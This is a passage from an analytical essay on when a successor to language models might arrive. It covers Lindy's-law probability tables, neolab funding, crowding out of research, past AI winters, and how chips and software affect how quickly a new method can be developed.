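Alexander works out only the case of a single change. The calculation for two is new here, though it uses the same assumption of one constant and unknown rate. After *a* years without a change, the chance of none in the next *t* years is *a* / (*a* + *t*), and the chance of exactly one is *at* / (*a* + *t*)². Subtracting both from 1 leaves the chance of at least two:

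> chance of two changes within *t* years = (*t* / (*a* + *t*))²

For *a* = 9, this reaches 50 percent when *t* is about 22 years. The median more than doubles because the two waits are connected. A long wait for the first change suggests that changes are rare, so the second will probably take a long time too.

The same formula also applies when AGI needs two particular discoveries and separate groups look for them at the same time. If each discovery has its own unknown rate, each has been outstanding for *a* years, and neither search is informative about the other, the chance of having both is the square of the chance of having a given one.

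The next paradigm might also not be the one AGI needs. If each new paradigm has a 50% chance of being the right one, useful changes come half as often, and the median wait doubles to 18 years. The table compares these cases.

| What AGI needs | Within 3 years, *a* = 9 | Within 10 years, *a* = 9 | Median, *a* = 9 | Within 10 years, *a* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next big change | 25% | 53% | 9 years | 38% |
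| One of the next changes, each with an even chance of being right | 14% | 36% | 18 years | 24% |
| Two big changes | 6% | 28% | 22 years | 15% |
| Three big changes | 2% | 15% | 35 years | 6% |

A sceptic can best answer Alexander on his own terms by arguing that AGI needs two or three changes as big as the transformer. They can then accept Lindy's law and still expect to wait decades, with only a small chance of having all the changes in the next three years. But very few rows of the table give a chance small enough to justify ignoring the coming decade. Even if AGI needs two changes as big as deep learning, which is a demanding requirement, the chance of getting both within ten years is about one in seven.

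All of these figures cover only the ideas, not the time needed to develop them, so the corresponding chances for AGI are lower. The earlier forecaster's 20 percent chance of a successor within ten years would be hard to reach if AGI needed three changes, and easy if the next one were enough and development were quick.

### Whether someone would have found it already

One objection to this is that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it, since many clever people have been looking and whoever found it would become extremely rich. *Foom & Doom 1* partly concedes this objection, which Byrnes associates with the safety researcher Paul Christiano. It agrees that when a technology could make a great deal of money, sudden breakthroughs rarely unlock huge new abilities that people could have had many years earlier.

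But people sometimes take a long time to find ideas that are simple in hindsight. Byrnes's examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo bat" that baseball players took up in 2025, which has its thickest part nearer the hands. He adds that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple way to reason about it. Designing a suitcase is very different from building a mind, and the examples show only that the objection has exceptions.

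Byrnes thinks the brain is a stronger reply. No published theory describes the cortex's learning algorithm well enough for anyone to build it, so at least one important method remains undiscovered. He thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, and because not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The cortex also consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers.

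This is a good answer to anyone who claims that language models must already be close to the best possible method, but it is much less useful for predicting when a better one will be found. People had long known from watching birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, yet the first aeroplane did not fly until 1903. A short set of instructions can also be very hard to guess. Much of the brain's structure may arise through chemistry and growth without being spelled out in the genome, so that a person who had read the whole genome would still not know how the cortex learns.

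Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have also been looking for decades. They have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations that some of these theories have inspired are toy models. If one of the theories were right and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that learned to see, speak and reason.

Lindy's law gives a rough estimate of how long this failure might continue. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the same formula for events that have never happened, with *a* as the length of the search so far. If neuroscientists have been looking for 60 years, the chance that they succeed in the next ten is 10/70, or 14 percent, and the median wait is another 60 years. Even 14 percent may be too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and *Limitations of Laplace’s rule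 of succession* says that the older rule on which they based theirs usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

But for most of those 60 years, nobody had a computer that could run the right algorithm at a useful size, so a correct theory might have looked like another toy. If the serious search began only when enough computing power became affordable, say in 2015, then *a* is 11 and the ten-year chance is 48 percent. Choosing between these starting dates is the same problem as choosing between a human lifetime and the whole of evolution as a measure of computation. A forecaster who gives some weight to each date will get a ten-year chance of perhaps one in four, which is consistent with Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years for superintelligence.

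The failed search is evidence mainly against finding a successor to the transformer by understanding the brain. A company could find one without that understanding, just as researchers invented the transformer without it.

### Whether a successor would start where language models stop

If Alexander is right that a new paradigm would start where language models stop and improve at the same rate, much of this uncertainty would not matter, because a forecaster could extend the present trend without knowing which method would sustain it.

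Aircraft speed records give the claim some support. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes them to three or four technologies, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. However, the last one, the ramjet, reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and that record still stands because nobody had enough economic reason to develop anything faster. AI companies have stronger reasons to continue, at least while investors are willing to pay for the attempt.

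A graph of records also makes new technologies seem to arrive just as the old ones stop improving. It shows a new technology only after it beats the old one, which leaves out the time it spent catching up. The first jet aircraft, which flew in 1939, was slower than the fastest propeller plane of that year, so it would not appear on a graph of speed records. The next paradigm in AI may likewise be worse than language models for years, and a graph of the best available systems would not show it during that time.

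Byrnes expects a brain-like system to look unimpressive next to a chatbot until very late, because it would have to work its way up to human understanding instead of absorbing it from human writing. He also sees no reason for it to improve at the same rate as chatbots. A 2020 study of scaling laws found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, followed different curves as they grew. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to differ from both, so he considers today's curves irrelevant to what comes next. The first commenter under his post replied that developers would have a weak version of any new method before a strong one, and might combine it with language models. In that case, progress could continue fairly smoothly along the existing trend, though the new method might also change that trend.

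Which of them is right probably depends on how closely the successor is related to language models. If developers build it by adding something to a language model, as they did with reasoning models, it starts with everything the model can already do, so Alexander's claim is almost true by definition. A different deep learning system might start well behind, unless developers can combine it with a language model or transfer what the model has learned. For a method unlike deep learning, there is no good reason to expect the same starting point or rate, and progress could be slower or much faster than the trend.

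Alexander expects companies to get past a wall in "a few months", which is also hard to reconcile with his use of Lindy's law. By that law, the chance of finding something as important as the transformer in any given six months is now only about 5 percent. The two can both be true if companies search much harder once scaling fails, or if a workable idea already exists and only needs someone willing to train it on a large scale.

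## Whether today's investment is finding a successor

Companies and investors are putting more money into AI than ever before, but most of it pays for language models: bigger training runs, products, and data centres for both. People who expect a successor soon often argue that this much investment should lead to a better method, if one exists. That argument works only if enough of the money goes to other methods, and if that funding would continue after language models had disappointed investors.

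The clearest example of spending on other methods is the money going to neolabs, start-ups that raise large sums for research before they have anything to sell. Until recently, the most ambitious AI research happened in universities or in corporate laboratories such as DeepMind, and start-ups looked for profitable uses of the results. One investor, in an article that Low (2026) reposted, calls a laboratory funded by venture capital "a new thing".

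### What the neolabs are trying

These are some of the largest neolabs that say they are looking beyond today's methods:

| Company | Reported funding | Valuation | What it is trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 | $32 billion | Undisclosed |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion in March 2026 | $3.5 billion before the new money | World models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion by June 2026 | $5 billion | Learning from rewards in simulated worlds |
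| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million in January 2026, $1 billion in October | $6 billion | Learning from less data |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion in December 2026 | About $10 billion sought | Automated cycles of improvement |

The five total about $7.5 billion. The Financial Times has cautioned that investors often pay such headline sums in stages, so the companies may not have all the money yet.

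AMI Labs is building on a design called JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022. The system turns its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it can ignore details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes two preprints from LeCun's circle in late May. One proved a formal result about what JEPA learns, while the other found that current world models are still brittle. AMI had about a dozen staff at the time and a multi-year research plan.

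Ineffable Intelligence is the company of David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Silver argues that language models can only recombine what people have already written, so he wants agents to discover new things by acting in simulated worlds and learning from the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that three of the company's new cofounders worked with him on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Games suit this method because a computer can easily play them millions of times and they always produce a winner. It is much less clear who will build a simulator for running a hospital. The earlier calculation of how little a model learns from each attempt also applies to Silver's agents, unless their simulated worlds give feedback much more often than a pass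 or fail at the end.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to assess, because Sutskever has published no research since founding it. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reports only that his new direction differs from his earlier work. The company's first billion was all cash, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024), not cloud credits, which a company can spend only on computing. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, gives a total of $8 billion but doesn't make clear how much came from Nvidia, so the $3 billion in the table may be far too low.

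Flapping Airplanes wants to train AI with less data and computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company's valuation quadrupled between January and October, though it has no product and only a couple of dozen staff. Accounts of its method differ. Rojas describes a "megakernel", a program that lets one chip do several kinds of work at once instead of sitting idle between tasks. That would make almost any AI cheaper, including language models, so it is not much of a successor on its own. In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, the investors Rosenberg and Kotite instead list the company under energy-based models. These score a whole proposed answer by how well it satisfies a set of constraints, then search for the answer with the best score, whereas a language model writes its answer one piece at a time.

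Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist, runs Discovery Loop. The company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops with a founding team of 43 by the time it announced its funding on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). In such a loop, an AI system proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if it helps and starts again. This is more a way of searching for methods than a method itself, so it could find a successor to language models or many small improvements to them.

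François Chollet co-founded a smaller neolab, Ndea, in early 2025. It combines deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so Ndea wants to use a neural network to pick the ones worth trying. If this works, the system should learn a new rule from very few examples, which Sutskever thinks language models do badly.

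Rosenberg and Kotite also list companies that work on continual learning, such as Core Automation and Adaption Labs, and others that work on diffusion, such as Inception Labs. A diffusion model drafts a whole block of text at once and refines it over several passes. Its backers mainly promise faster answers, which would be valuable but wouldn't give the model any ability that language models lack.

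Together, these companies are working on nearly every gap that critics of language models name, so whichever critic is right, at least one company is probably working on the problem. But not every neolab is looking for a successor to language models. Thinking Machines, one of the best funded, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It sells Tinker, a service for adapting existing language models, and according to Rojas it now earns more than $100 million a year.

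### The search as a share of AI spending

Estimates of how much the neolabs have raised vary widely. Rojas cites a count of 29 companies with $23 billion, Rosenberg and Kotite count more than 40 with $40 billion, and the venture firm Leonis Capital counts 119 with $94.3 billion since 2024. The first and last counts both average about $790 million per company, so the difference between them seems to come mostly from which companies are included. Leonis, for instance, includes robotics and AI for science.

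The most useful figure covers only neolabs that pursue general intelligence. Rosenberg and Kotite put these labs' funding at $15 billion as of June 2026, about 4 percent of the nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs, the handful of companies with the most advanced models. But the two totals built up over different periods, and OpenAI has been raising money since 2015.

Comparing one year's fundraising gives a slightly higher share. Rosenberg and Kotite's figures imply that neolabs of all kinds raised about $37 billion in the year to June 2026. If the proportion that went to general intelligence was the same as in their overall total, it received about $14 billion. American AI start-ups raised $222 billion in 2025, according to figures Low cites from the data firm PitchBook. The search for new methods therefore makes up around 6 percent, though the two years overlap by only six months and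 some of the neolabs are European.

The spending figures are even more lopsided than the fundraising figures. If these neolabs spend their $15 billion over two or three years, they will spend $5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent about $17.6 billion on its operations in three months. At that rate, it would spend $70 billion a year. All the neolabs looking for general intelligence together therefore probably spend about a tenth as much as one maker of language models. The gap is wider still when data centres are included. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, a large part of it for AI, and the neolabs' yearly spending is 1 to 2 percent of that.

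These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The $15 billion inflates the share by including companies such as Thinking Machines that mostly improve language models, but it also leaves out university research and anything the big companies do themselves. If Anthropic devoted 5 percent of its spending to radically different methods, that would be $3.5 billion a year, or roughly 50 to 70 percent of the estimate for all the neolabs combined.

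Valuations give a similar impression. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), in *The Neolab Wild West*, calculate that "frontier generalists" account for 93.6 percent of the $1.68 trillion private value of AI laboratories. The remaining 6 percent doesn't measure the search for new methods, because they count Safe Superintelligence as a frontier generalist, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the remainder includes biotechnology and voice companies.

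These counts come from investors in the companies being counted. Rosenberg and Kotite are partners at Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's funding, and Joshi and colleagues' firm has backed the world-model company World Labs. They have good reason to describe neolabs as a large and growing movement, so it is more convincing when their own numbers show how small the neolabs are next to the rest of the industry.

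The search for a successor gets only a few cents of every dollar spent on AI, but it isn't short of money by any historical standard. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years from OpenAI's founding to the release of ChatGPT, according to Rosenberg and Kotite. The neolabs that pursue general intelligence have raised nearly three times as much, most of it within a year. The first demonstration of a new method can also cost very little. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips.

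A typical neolab spends well over half its money on computing power, and Rosenberg and Kotite think guaranteed access to chips for several years has replaced capital as the main constraint. The big companies have already reserved much of the supply. A neolab with a good idea can probably test it at a modest scale, but it might struggle to find out whether the idea works at the scale of a leading language model.

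### New methods inside the large companies

Much of the search for a successor may be hidden from outsiders. Alexander supposes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the frontier labs have proposals for new paradigms "lying around" but don't pursue them because scaling still works.

An invented example shows why this could be sensible. A company has $1 billion for one large training run. A bigger language model will reliably bring in $3 billion. A new method has a 5 percent chance of bringing in $20 billion and will otherwise bring in nothing. That averages out to $1 billion, so the company trains the language model. Now suppose language models plateau, and the next one would bring in only $500 million. The new method would then be the better choice, even though its odds and payoff are the same as before.

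If this is how companies think, today's investment is weaker evidence about the search for a successor than its size suggests, because most of it is committed to something else. After a plateau, the same companies would turn a much larger part of their money, chips and staff towards the alternatives. A forecaster who assumes that language models will fail should therefore allow for the search growing several times over within a year, as long as the companies can still pay for it.

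Alexander's claim is too strong if it means that large companies ignore new methods. In 2025, Google released an experimental text model that uses diffusion, a world model called Genie 3 that generates scenes a user can move around in, and research on a network that changes different parts of itself at different speeds to learn continually. These cover half of the approaches that Rosenberg and Kotite attribute to neolabs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, only a small part of it on the final training runs of released models and the rest on experiments and unreleased models. Most of the experiments were probably meant to improve language models, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many weren't.

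Where researchers choose to work is some evidence for Alexander's view. More than 40 founders of neolabs came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Constantin describes Silver as rebuilding a team from before DeepMind "reorganised itself around shipping Gemini", Google's language model. If DeepMind had been eager to bet very heavily on reinforcement learning alone, Silver might not have had to leave to do so. Large companies seem willing to try many things at small scale but very few at full scale.

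This doesn't settle how many good unused ideas there are. A shelved proposal may have failed for a reason that more computing power won't fix. Alexander's "few months" of confusion after a plateau would be plausible if the companies already have several methods that work on small problems, but wildly optimistic if they have only rough ideas.

### Whether language models crowd out the alternatives

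A sceptic can go further and argue that the boom is delaying a successor. Chollet made this argument in 2024, when he complained of a delay of five to ten years. He told Patel that OpenAI's success had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", so that everyone was working on the same thing. A few years earlier, he recalled, researchers had shared results freely and tried a wider range of ideas.

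Some data from around that time support both complaints. Movva and colleagues analysed 17,000 papers for *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*. Half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers to the subject from other parts of computer science. Industry's share of the papers fell, largely because Google and other big technology companies were publishing less. The study doesn't show what the newcomers would have done otherwise. Some would have worked on a rival to language models, but many would have worked on unrelated subjects such as databases.

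The loss of openness may harm the search more than the loss of people. When Google's researchers published the transformer, anyone could use it, and OpenAI did. Today Google might well keep an equally important discovery secret. This matters most if AGI needs two or three discoveries instead of one. It might, for example, need both a model that remembers what it has learned and a good world model, and a different company might work out how to make each. If both companies published, somebody would probably combine the two discoveries within a year, but if they kept them secret, each would have to make the other's discovery itself or wait until an employee changed jobs. Safe Superintelligence is supposed to be part of the search, but it doesn't help anyone else's as long as it publishes nothing.

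Crowding out reduces the share of researchers who work on alternatives to language models, but the field has also grown. Suppose that 10,000 people worked on AI before the boom, half of them on alternatives, and that 100,000 work on it now, 5 percent of them on alternatives. The number working on alternatives would still be 5,000. Chollet is right about a delay only if the share has fallen faster than the field has grown. That may have been true in 2023, but it is harder to believe now. Venture funding for model developers outside the frontier labs was below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024, and in the first half of 2026 the neolabs raised about $26 billion.

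Some researchers are also leaving language models because they are bored with them. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who began to feel in his eighth year of studying language models that he was hitting a dead end. He thought the fundamental research was over and said, "Now it's just applications." He gave up his studies at Brown University and started a company, Overworld, to build AI that can understand and navigate a world. He had trained during the language model boom, and investors who had made money from it were ready to listen to people like him. So investment in language models can crowd out alternatives in the short run but help them a few years later.

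Commercial success could still reduce the reward for finding a successor. If language models can do three quarters of remote work, a new method that can do all of it has to compete with a cheap and familiar product for the easy part, and only the last quarter is new business. Erdil estimates that all remote work is worth about $20 trillion a year, so the last quarter would be worth $5 trillion, which is still enough to keep people looking. Some people who fear the successor more than they fear language models hope that this effect is strong, and want governments to encourage AI products while discouraging basic research. The plan would backfire if popular products drew more people into basic research than they kept out, which is roughly what has happened since ChatGPT.

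Chollet's objection is a good reason not to treat total AI investment as investment in a successor. The focus on language models probably did slow work on alternatives for a while. The objection is weaker as a forecast for the late 2020s, and weakest after a plateau, because language models would then no longer crowd out other research.

### What would survive a bust

However, a plateau might frighten investors away from AI altogether instead of setting off a richer search for a successor. Companies have borrowed and built on the expectation that models will keep improving. If the models don't, share prices could collapse, start-ups could fail to raise their next round, and large companies could cut whatever doesn't earn money soon. In that case, the plateau would delay the successor to language models.

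Funding for AI has fallen before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI's lack of progress in a report for a British research council, and Britain cut its support for the field. DARPA, the American military research agency that had paid for much of the early work, grew impatient at about the same time and cut its spending too. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many of these ran on specialised computers. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending again. People call these periods of low funding AI winters, and usually date them from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 into the 1990s.

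In an online discussion, someone told Byrnes that AI winters have lasted as long as 30 years, so there is no guarantee that the field won't stall again. By the usual dates, neither winter lasted that long. Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee but called this "the wrong threshold". To justify relaxing about AI, a stall would have to be very likely, not just possible.

The winters also did less damage to new ideas than to funding. Neural networks had been unfashionable since the end of the 1960s, yet in 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains nearly all of them. LeCun used it to read handwritten digits at Bell Labs in 1989, two years into the second winter, and in 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM, for years the leading network for processing text. The second winter was a collapse of expert systems, and neural networks,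 which eventually succeeded them, were being developed separately. But these are ideas that survived, and nobody can list the ones that were abandoned for lack of funding. Neural networks also took more than twenty more years to become important, mostly because computers were too slow.

### How far funding could fall

In June 2026 LeCun warned that AI laboratories face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Constantin also notes that LeCun is selling an alternative to language models. A plateau would make it harder for the laboratories to raise prices. Joshi and colleagues observe that developers of free models have copied every major advance in model design of the past three years. The leaders can charge more than their imitators as long as they keep improving, but if they stop, the imitators catch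 up and prices fall.

Unlike AI laboratories in the 1970s, the leading companies have customers. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, and its operating loss in the third was only about 3 percent of revenue. If investors disappeared and nothing else changed, it could keep running its existing models and pay for a fair amount of research. But it has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is equal to 13 years of revenue at the present rate. Those commitments only make sense if revenue keeps growing quickly. After a plateau, Anthropic might have to renegotiate the contracts, and its suppliers would be in trouble too.

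Suppose Anthropic's product stopped improving and its revenue halved, to $34 billion a year. The company would then have a strong motive to look for a new method. If it spent a twentieth of its revenue on the search, that would be $1.7 billion a year, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together raised in an average year before ChatGPT. But it would also have angry creditors, and managers in a crisis often cut speculative research first.

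Neolabs would be in more danger, because most of them have no revenue. In biotechnology, where investors also wait years for a product, a company raises more money as its drug passes each stage of clinical trials. Neolabs have no equivalent milestones, and Leonis finds that investors' enthusiasm for one round can become a reason to pay more in the next. If a neolab's last valuation was based partly on excitement, there may be little to support the next one when the excitement is gone. Investors who have promised to pay in stages might also find a reason to withhold the rest.

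One of the founders of Flapping Airplanes told Bloomberg that demand for AI will outpace the supply of chips and data, so the winner will be whoever gets the most out of both. In a bust, chips would be plentiful and cheap, and a method for saving them would be worth much less. But LeCun's case to investors would get stronger, since he has been telling them for years that language models would fail. Leonis expects money to shift among different kinds of investors more than it expects a general collapse.

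Several things would soften a bust. A company with a dozen researchers and $1 billion in the bank can wait out a fairly long recession if it spends carefully. Governments might also step in. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the stock market dropped so much that President Trump intervened to get Nvidia's chief executive reinstated. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came that same month, so investors can panic even when AI is doing very well. A bust could therefore come before a plateau, or without one.

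University researchers could carry on too. According to an estimate in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, which many research grants could cover. In a bust, the price would probably drop as data centres competed for customers.

Suppose that the forecaster who gives a successor a 20 percent chance of leading to AGI within ten years had assumed today's level of funding. The table shows how her forecast would change if a bust started tomorrow and funding then recovered completely. In the first column of results, the yearly chance of success falls in proportion to funding. In the second, it falls with the square root of funding, so a quarter of the money gives half the chance. The second assumption would be more realistic if researchers cut their least promising projects first.

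| Fall in funding | Ten-year chance, proportional | Ten-year chance, square root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Half, for six years | 14% | 17% |
| 90 percent, for six years | 10% | 12% |
| 90 percent, for all ten years | 2% | 7% |

A 90 percent collapse that lasts as long as the first AI winter would cut her chance roughly in half. To bring it close to zero, a collapse of that size would have to begin almost at once, last the whole decade, and hurt the best projects as badly as the worst. Such a bust is possible, and anyone who thinks it likely has a better argument for a long wait than one based on the limits of language models. But that argument requires predicting what investors, customers and governments will do, and knowing what a transformer can't learn helps very little with that.

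## How long a new approach takes to become powerful

After researchers first demonstrate a new method, developers still have to make it powerful. The transformer is the best recent guide to how long that takes. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. Getting from the transformer to GPT-4 took a little under six years.

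### What filled the six years

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes counts five years, starting in 2018, when, he says, language models did not yet exist. He thinks the next paradigm could develop faster because developers spent much of that time on obstacles that will not return. They had to build huge data centres and train many experts in machine learning, in splitting one job across many chips, and in getting the most out of each chip. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that "we've already scaled up". He expects that if somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

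Google's researchers estimated that their largest model of 2017 took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly a million times as many. A large company could now use that much computing power on a new approach from the start. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. A company with 100,000 such chips could repeat a training run of GPT-4's size in about six days.

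But developers also used those years for research. They learned to turn a text predictor into a helpful chatbot, and they corrected mistakes. Until 2022, for example, they made their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. Byrnes explains in the February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this took so long to notice because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs. A new method could contain similar mistakes that nobody can find on a small scale. Having the data centres ready would shorten the search for them, but developers would still have to do it.

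A simple formula shows how much the division between building and research matters:

> new development time = research time + building time / speed-up

Suppose building now goes six times faster and research goes no faster. If the transformer's six years were half building and half research, the next method would take 3 + 3/6 = 3.5 years. If five of the six years were building, it would take 1 + 5/6, or about 1.8 years. The estimate therefore changes by a year or two depending on how large a share Alexander means by "most", and nobody has measured the real proportions.

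A sceptic can object that GPT-4 was not a general intelligence. If step 1 of the argument is right, no amount of further development would have made it one, so the transformer's history shows only how fast a method can become impressive. The transformer is also an example selected for its success, and other methods have taken longer. Researchers had versions of backpropagation by about 1970, but deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012. Byrnes has replied to a similar sceptic that some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, so an even chance of getting from obscure papers to AGI within seven years is a reasonable starting point. That is a fair answer to someone who puts the chance below 10 percent, but a better estimate has to consider what a new method would need and how much of it already exists.

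### Chips and data centres

Training a language model consists mostly of matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies long lists of numbers and adds up the results. According to *LENS* (2026), AI chips devote much of their area to this operation. Any successor to language models that also relies on it could use existing data centres. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a design quite unlike a transformer, in which each part of the network responds only to its neighbours. In training it still works as an ordinary convolutional network, a type that researchers have long used for images, so it benefits fully from today's chips. LeCun's world models are also deep networks and should run well on these chips.

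Other ideas fit the chips badly. The classic account of this problem is *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled one instruction at a time and repeatedly fetched numbers from memory, so they were very slow at matrix multiplication. Graphics chips, which companies had designed for video games, could do many simple calculations at once, but researchers only began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

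Today's AI chips favour methods that resemble deep learning. In 2017, the same year as the transformer, researchers proposed capsule networks, which were meant to recognise an object from any angle by keeping track of how its parts fit together. Hooker reports that these ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance "falls off a cliff" on AI chips. *High-Performance Tensor Formulation of the Viterbi Algorithm for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) gives a more recent example. The Viterbi algorithm works out the most likely sequence of hidden events behind some data. At each step it has to pick the largest of several numbers, so it doesn't map directly onto AI chips, which specialise in multiplying and adding.

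Sparsity may be the most important mismatch for Byrnes's forecast. A neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, whereas most artificial networks connect nearly everything in one layer to everything in the next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies transformers with most of their connections set to zero, argues that such networks can never match dense ones in efficiency, even on chips designed for them, because the wiring needed to bring any number to any part of the chip takes up space. If a brain-like method depended on this kind of sparsity, a data centre would be much less useful for it than its size suggests.

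Some of the newest chips are also more specialised than those Hooker wrote about. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, finds that designers increasingly add support for the transformer's attention mechanism. The start-up Etched has gone further and built a chip that Schilling, in *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*, describes as the transformer cast in silicon. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Стартап Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд* that investors valued the company at $21 billion in August and that its first customer was already using the chips. Lilly (2026) reports in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* that in the same month the chipmaker AMD bought Taalas, which builds individual AI models directly into the hardware. A new paradigm would make a chip built for one model useless, and the next version of that model might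 too.

However, these chips are for inference, which means running a finished model. Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*, notes that Etched's product isn't meant for training. Developers train models on more flexible chips, and a new method would need those first. Specialised hardware also hasn't stopped all work on alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that it might lead the industry to neglect text diffusion, but Google released its experimental diffusion model that same year.

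The table shows how long two training runs would take on the same imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips if a new method suited the chips poorly and so used them less efficiently than a transformer does.

| Efficiency compared with a transformer | One human lifetime of computation (3 × 10²³ operations) | A run of GPT-4's size (2 × 10²⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 hours | 6 days |
| A tenth | 21 hours | 8 weeks |
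| A hundredth | 9 days | 19 months |

If the new method needs only as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, even a hundredfold penalty would hardly delay a large company. If it needs as much as GPT-4 did, the same penalty would make experiments very slow, and developers would want new chips. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new generation of chips took two to three years to develop and cost $30 million to $80 million. Today's companies could easily afford that, but the development time would be a significant delay. Hardware made from new materials takes longer, perhaps 10 to 20 years.

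The hardware lottery probably does more to delay a new idea's first striking demonstration than to slow its development afterwards. Researchers test ideas on the chips they have, and an idea that runs very badly on those chips is unlikely to produce a striking demonstration, so nobody begins to develop it. An idea that does produce one usually runs reasonably well on them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how the same selection favours the transformer, because a design that trains efficiently attracts better tools and more money, which make it look inevitable. A sceptic can therefore use Hooker's argument to defend a long wait for a new idea, but it offers less support for slow development once the idea has arrived.

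### Software and engineers

Hooker also describes a software lottery. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, two programming languages that suited the logical rules of expert systems. Neural networks were hard to build in these languages, and most researchers who worked on them wrote their own low-level code. Today, a researcher can download free software that spreads a training job over thousands of chips, saves its progress and shows when something has gone wrong.

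People disagree about how much of this would carry over to a new paradigm. One sceptic compared the argument to saying in 2020 that the effort put into Google's search engine would make language models easy to build. Byrnes answered that tools from the boom in cloud computing did help deep learning a few years later, though he wasn't sure by how much. General tools for running large computing jobs should help almost any successor. PyTorch, the most popular package for building neural networks, is useful mainly because it automatically works out how to adjust each weight to reduce an error. A method that learned in some other way would benefit much less from it.

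The first version of a new method would probably also be slow. In his essay on algorithmic progress, Byrnes guesses that careful engineering can make a hasty early program about 20 times faster, and that a threefold gain may still remain many months later. One such improvement, a faster way of computing attention called FlashAttention, tripled the speed of some training runs by itself. These gains are limited, because a chip can't be more than fully busy, but the industry now has thousands of people to work on them. An engineer who has learned to keep 10,000 chips busy with a transformer could do it with another network. She wouldn't know which settings make the new method learn well, though, and her experience with transformers might even mislead her.

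The Go-playing program AlphaGo shows how much cheaper a method can become once other people have the tools. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, a former DeepMind researcher describes rebuilding it on his own. The original took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. He says it now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, thanks partly to AI that writes code. He also had a published method to follow, which the first team to develop a new paradigm won't have.

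### Data and training environments

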